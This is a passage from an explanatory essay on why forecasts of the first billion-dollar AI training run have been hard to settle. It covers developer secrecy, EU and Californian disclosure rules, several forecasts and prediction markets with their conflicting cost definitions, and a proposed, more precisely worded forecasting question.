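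More detailed financial statements wouldn't help much unless they showed how companies used their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies keep a database of everything their chips do, as part of a plan for slowing down AI development. Each entry would record the chip type, GPU-hours, purpose of the work and model involved. They estimate that auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if a company tried hard to mislead them.

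With such a database, a company could add up the hours recorded for one model's pretraining and RL and multiply them by a rental price. The public might still not see the result. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, outsiders get only the percentages for broad uses such as research and serving customers.

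## Why have forecasts of a billion-dollar run been hard to settle?

Forecasters have been predicting when the first billion-dollar training run will happen since at least 2023, but outsiders can't check whether most of these forecasts were right. Developers keep the relevant numbers secret, and forecasters often didn't specify which costs should count.

### What developers stopped publishing

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it published the training compute, so outsiders could estimate the run's cost. The cloud company Lambda estimated it at a little over $4.6 million, according to Meyer's *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (2024). In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety.

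Nathan Benaich, a venture capitalist who publishes an annual survey of the field, wrote in *Welcome to State of AI Report 2023* (2023) that by autumn 2023 some technical reports on leading language models contained nothing useful to researchers, and some labs had stopped producing them. He notes that an OpenAI co-founder had called the company's original philosophy of openness "flat out … wrong". The survey was noncommittal about the companies' motives. In a passage quoted by TIME (2023), it linked "a culture of opacity" to rising economic stakes and safety concerns, but added "you can choose what to believe". Critics of OpenAI suggested that the company also withheld details of its training data because they might help copyright holders sue.

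Competition is the most convincing reason for hiding the cost of a run. A rival that knows the chip-hours can work out how efficiently a developer trains, and Anthropic accepted that even its vague disclosure of December 2026 would hurt its position somewhat. Safety is a weaker reason, since knowing that a run took 200 million chip-hours would not much help someone build a dangerous model. Concerns about copyright involve data and have little to do with chips.

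Companies still publish numbers that make them look good. DeepSeek reported a very low training cost, and xAI boasted about a very large cluster. Outsiders therefore know a fair amount about some unusually cheap runs and some unusually large clusters, but much less about the runs and clusters in between.

### What regulators receive

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the training compute, training time and known or estimated energy use, and to give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, includes a standard form for the documentation.

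With these documents, officials could estimate a run's cost much more accurately than outsiders can. In Epoch AI's calculation for Grok 4, each H100-hour took about 1.3 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so officials could find the chip-hours for a similar cluster by dividing its energy total by that figure. The Act does not require a cost figure, but the chip-hours are the hard part of estimating one.

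Very little of this reaches the public. Officials must protect trade secrets in the documents, and the code only encourages developers to consider publishing them. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but it doesn't cover chips. The Commission must also publish a list of models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model above 10^25 FLOP. Being on that list indicates little about a model's cost, because a run at that threshold costs only about $14 million on rented H100s.

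The Act also gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. These include some of the most interesting cases, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4.

American state law produces even less public information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but developers don't have to publish the number of operations or the cost. New York had planned to use a cost test but dropped it.

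Dean and Larsen suggest that companies could first publish an audited breakdown of their computing through the SB 53 framework, perhaps every two weeks. They would prefer financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real liability. The breakdown would include the ratios for converting different chips into a common unit, but not the hours for a particular model.

### The 2022 tournament

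In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. One question was "How much will be spent on compute in the largest AI experiment", with separate answers for the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. If there was no authoritative source, a panel of experts would decide the answer.

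XPT participants submitted their last forecasts in October 2022. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports median forecasts for 2024 of $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. Some teams argued that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years and that a shortage of data would keep models small. One team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

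The answers roughly imply when a run would cost a billion dollars, though the question did not mention that amount. Hadshar infers from the forecasts for 2024 and 2050 that the experts expected spending to grow by 5.7 to 19.5 per cent a year and the superforecasters by 6.4 to 11 per cent. At the highest of these rates, the experts' $60 million would reach a billion dollars in about 2041 and the superforecasters' $35 million in about 2057. Epoch AI was then using growth of 34 to 91 per cent a year from $60 million in 2023, which would reach a billion dollars between 2027 and 2033.

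The organisers have since reviewed the 38 questions, out of 172, with known outcomes. Their summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, includes results for AI benchmarks but none for spending. On four benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and domain experts 24.6 per cent. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Both findings are consistent with the spending forecasts, which were low because many participants expected an existing trend to stop.

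### The State of AI Report's prediction

Benaich's survey ends each year with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. One prediction in the 12 October 2023 edition was that the "GenAI scaling craze" would lead a group to "spend >$1B to train a single large-scale model", as worded on the scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*.

*State of AI Report* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024) graded its own forecast of a billion-dollar training run "NO" on 10 October 2024, with the explanation "Not quite yet - let's give it another year," and gave no cost for any model. Its ten predictions for the following year included none about training costs, so the extra year passed without another grade.

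The grade was probably right if the prediction was about a final training run. GPT-4.5 is the most expensive known candidate from those twelve months, and the central estimate for its final run is $392 million. But "spend to train" could also cover failed attempts and staff. On that reading, spending on GPT-4.5 may have been close to a billion dollars by October 2024, before OpenAI had announced the model.

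State of AI Report (2026), an analysis of its authors' record, suggests that the prediction came true late. It lists the prediction among the misses that were right about the direction and wrong about the timing, "then overtaken by events", but doesn't name the events. The authors' rules require a one-line justification for every verdict, but this remark is about an old verdict and has none. The suggestion is reasonable for the cost of developing a model, but for the cost of a single run it goes further than the public evidence supports.

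### Dario Amodei's remarks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted a billion-dollar training run more than once, but no one was formally responsible for judging whether his predictions came true. Meyer reports that in August 2023 Amodei suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model". In 2024 he said that models then in training cost about a billion dollars.

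It is unclear what he was counting. Cottier and colleagues infer that the 2024 remark was about amortised cost. They also report that he expected "up to ten billion-dollar training runs" over the next two years, which could mean ten runs at a billion dollars each or single runs at ten billion. The second reading fits his 2023 remark better.

Amodei doesn't seem to have meant Anthropic's own models, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost only a few tens of millions of dollars. GPT-4.5 is a better match. OpenAI probably began GPT-4.5's final training run in May 2024, and the whole project may have cost around a billion dollars. But Amodei would have had to rely on industry gossip for a competitor's costs, and he may have been describing what companies planned to spend.

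### The projection for the start of 2027

Cottier and colleagues' projection is the most carefully defined of these forecasts, but it has two versions. They write in their abstract that, if the trend continues, "the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027". In the body of the study, they project that the most expensive "publicly announced model" would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. A secret run could therefore fulfil only the version in the abstract.

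The calculation starts from GPT-4's amortised cost of $40 million in March 2023 and multiplies it by 2.4 for each year:

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

The confidence interval for the growth rate, 2.0 to 2.9, gives a cost between about $560 million and $2.3 billion. With the same interval, the trend passes a billion dollars between March 2026 and November 2027. Neither range includes the uncertainty about GPT-4's own cost.

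An extrapolated trend is also a weaker claim than a forecast. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Meyer that a similar projection of $140 billion by 2030 was "a naive extrapolation based on historical data".

The projection has held up well so far. The trend gives about $300 million for July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that month, cost $490 million. As of early December 2026, the deadline is less than four weeks away, but its passing will not settle much because nobody has published an amortised cost for any of the year's largest models. GPT-6 Astra could have cost a billion dollars at rental prices but less than that on an amortised basis, since amortised costs are often lower.

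### Metaculus and Manifold

In *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimate the highest cost of a training run for each of several years. For one of those years, the final result was $178 million. The forecasters' median had been $128 million, and they had given a 0.2 per cent chance of a cost above a billion dollars. For the years still open, the medians were $379 million, $873 million and about a billion dollars or more. The question drew 25 forecasters and was part of *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, a joint project between Metaculus and journalists at Vox.

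On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the question *How many billion dollar AI training runs will occur in 2024?* covered runs completed that year "that cost a total of $1 billion nominal dollars or more". Most of the spending had to take place in 2024. Hardware, electricity, staff and data could all count if they were new expenses to train a new model. In December 2024 traders put a 73 per cent chance on zero such runs.

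Traders on Manifold saw the difficulties early. One pointed out that even American labs were reluctant to give exact costs and that government projects would be more secretive still. Another asked whether it would count as "2 runs or 1 doubled-up run" if OpenAI spent a billion dollars on a failed attempt at GPT-5, fixed the errors and released a later version. OpenAI's repeated attempts at Orion, which became GPT-4.5, resembled this scenario.

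A later Manifold question, *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced with >$1B total compute*, has a deadline of 31 December 2026. It resolves to Yes if a lab discloses such a run or someone reliably reports one. Acceptable evidence includes a statement by the developer, a research paper with a credible estimate, and a calculation by Epoch AI from a disclosed FLOP count and market prices. The listed probability of 55 per cent means very little, because the market had no traders.

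### Why the verdicts are missing or doubtful

The table shows how much the forecasts differ in what they count.

| Forecast | Unit | Costs included | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | "Largest AI experiment" | Compute | No result in the organisers' summary |
| State of AI Report, 2023 | "Single large-scale model" | Unstated | Miss, according to its authors |
| Amodei, 2023 and 2024 | Model | Unstated | No formal judge |
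| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | Publicly announced model | Amortised hardware and electricity | Deadline at the start of 2027 |
| Metaculus | Most expensive run of the year | Probably rental prices, judging by the result | $178 million for one year |
| Manifold, for 2024 | Completed run | New spending on hardware, staff, data and more | 73% on zero in December 2024 |
| Manifold, for 2026 | Run for a single model | Compute | Deadline on 31 December 2026 |

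Secrecy is the most basic problem, but it prevents a verdict only when the true cost may be near the threshold. It is clear without any disclosure that the $10 billion model Amodei forecast for 2025 did not appear. OpenAI's entire R&D payment to Microsoft that year was $10.59 billion, and the estimate for Grok 4 would have to be too low by a factor of 20 for that model to have cost $10 billion. A forecast of a billion-dollar run in 2026 is much harder to judge, because plausible costs for the largest models range from below $1 billion to above it.

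When a forecasting question doesn't specify how to calculate cost, the method chosen can determine whether a forecast looks accurate. The $178 million answer on Metaculus is close to Stanford HAI's figures for Gemini Ultra ($192 million) and Llama 3.1 405B ($170 million), which use published cloud prices. That answer was above the forecasters' median. With Epoch AI's amortised figures, it would have been $40 million or $50 million, below their lower quartile of $60 million.

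The tournament's forecasts are hard to score for the same reason. The superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for 2024 is close to an amortised cost of $40 million for GPT-4, but it is less than a fifth of the figure for Gemini Ultra based on published prices and less than a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4.5. A panel would have had to choose between these figures before it could judge anyone's accuracy.

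Whether a forecast has come true also depends on the unit it uses. An "experiment" can be a trial run or a failed attempt, neither of which is part of a final run. The cost of a "model" can include pretraining from an earlier release, so it can pass a billion dollars even if no single stretch of training did. One team in the tournament doubted that the idea of a single AI experiment would still make sense by 2050, because it expected developers to improve long-lived models gradually. Developers were already doing something like this by 2025.

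Most of these forecasts also depend on Epoch AI's data, directly or through Stanford HAI. Manifold's 2026 question names no other outside organisation. Forecasts that count operations instead of dollars can have the same dependence. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) sets its threshold at 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, which avoids having to choose a price. But according to its background information, training compute is often proprietary, and the current record it gives comes from Epoch AI.

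Epoch AI counts only publicly announced, notable models whose compute it can estimate, so a question that relies on its database can resolve to No just because a developer revealed nothing. Manifold's wording is stricter because it allows an Epoch AI calculation only from a disclosed FLOP count, and xAI never disclosed one for Grok 4.

Finally, evidence about training runs often becomes public only after people have made judgments that depend on it. As a trader on Manifold noted, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022, but the public learned this only in 2023. Hadshar writes that when the tournament's forecasts closed in October 2022, it was still unclear how much OpenAI was spending on the model. Participants were therefore predicting the largest run of the next two years without knowing that a run larger than the superforecasters' median forecast had probably already taken place.

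The same pattern occurred on a larger scale with GPT-4.5. Its final training run probably ended in September 2024, but OpenAI didn't release the model until February 2025. By then Benaich and Chalmers had graded their prediction and Manifold's deadline for 2024 had passed. Later evidence can also lower an estimate, as Anthropic's disclosure did for the Claude Opus models.

### One model, two verdicts

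Grok 3 is a good test of the forecast question's wording because its total chip time is public. Manifold's two rules are both reasonable, but applying them to Grok 3 leads to opposite answers.

| | Rule for 2026 | Rule for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Compute for one run, at market prices | New spending for the purpose of training a new model, including hardware |
| Calculation | 200 million H100-hours × $2 | 100,000 H100s × $30,000 to $60,000 |
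| Cost of Grok 3 | $400 million | $3 billion to $6 billion |
| Over a billion dollars? | No | **Yes** |

The 2024 rule excludes spending associated with earlier models but does not mention later ones, so a judge could fairly count the whole chip purchase. A trader could still object that xAI also used the chips for later models. Grok 3 would have failed that question anyway, because xAI was still training it in February 2025.

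The broader rule, which counts the full price of the hardware, makes even cheap runs look expensive. Benaich and Chalmers note that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s. Those GPUs would have cost $500 million to $970 million with their servers and networking, but the compute the run used was worth about $62 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

The 2026 rule is also ambiguous, because "market GPU-hour pricing" could mean contract rental rates or published ones. At published rates, Grok 3 cost about $1.1 billion, which changes the answer to Yes.

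### A question that could be settled

A better question would fix the price in advance and allow for the possibility that nobody knows the answer. Here is one version:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Will OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI release a model in 2027 whose training run cost at least $1 billion? |
| Scope | The run includes all pretraining behind the model, even if earlier models share it, and all later training up to release. It includes chip time for generating attempts in reinforcement learning. It excludes experiments, abandoned attempts, teacher models, data and staff. |
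| Price | An H100-hour costs $2.00 and a GB200-hour costs $2.84, whoever owns the chips. Any other chip costs the same as a GB200 per unit of peak 16-bit speed. |
| Source | Judges use chip-hours published by the developer, a regulator or an auditor. Otherwise they use estimates with a published method and an 80 per cent range, from at least two groups that worked out the chip-hours separately. |
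| Uncertainty | Yes if some model's whole range is above $1 billion in every accepted estimate. No if every eligible model's whole range is below it. Otherwise undetermined. |
| Judgement | Three judges, named when the question opens, decide on 31 December 2028. |

The fixed prices turn the threshold into a number of chip-hours, 500 million for the H100 or about 352 million for the GB200, which is 147 days on 100,000 chips. A developer could settle the question by publishing its total chip-hours, without revealing its contracts, and forecasters would not have to predict rental prices. Requiring two separate estimates reduces the dependence on Epoch AI, and the extra year leaves time for late disclosures.

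Under this rule, GPT-4.5's 80 per cent range of $205 million to $750 million would count towards a No if a second group agreed. GPT-6 Astra would be undetermined, because the chances that it cost a billion dollars are about even. That result would disappoint people who had bet on the question, but it describes the evidence better than a No based only on a lack of published information.

Resolving these forecasts as No would be hard. A single large Gemini model without a usable cost estimate would be enough to prevent a No, and Google publishes very little of the information needed to make one. Judges could accept an upper limit on cost based on a company's total number of chips, but for Google that limit would be far above a billion dollars.

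The question would also leave out failed runs, teacher models and models kept for internal use, any of which could cost more than the model that customers see. It excludes Chinese developers and governments, whose runs would be even harder to check. Because it uses a fixed price rather than what companies pay, a run on expensive chips rented short-term could cost a billion dollars in cash and still fall well below the threshold.
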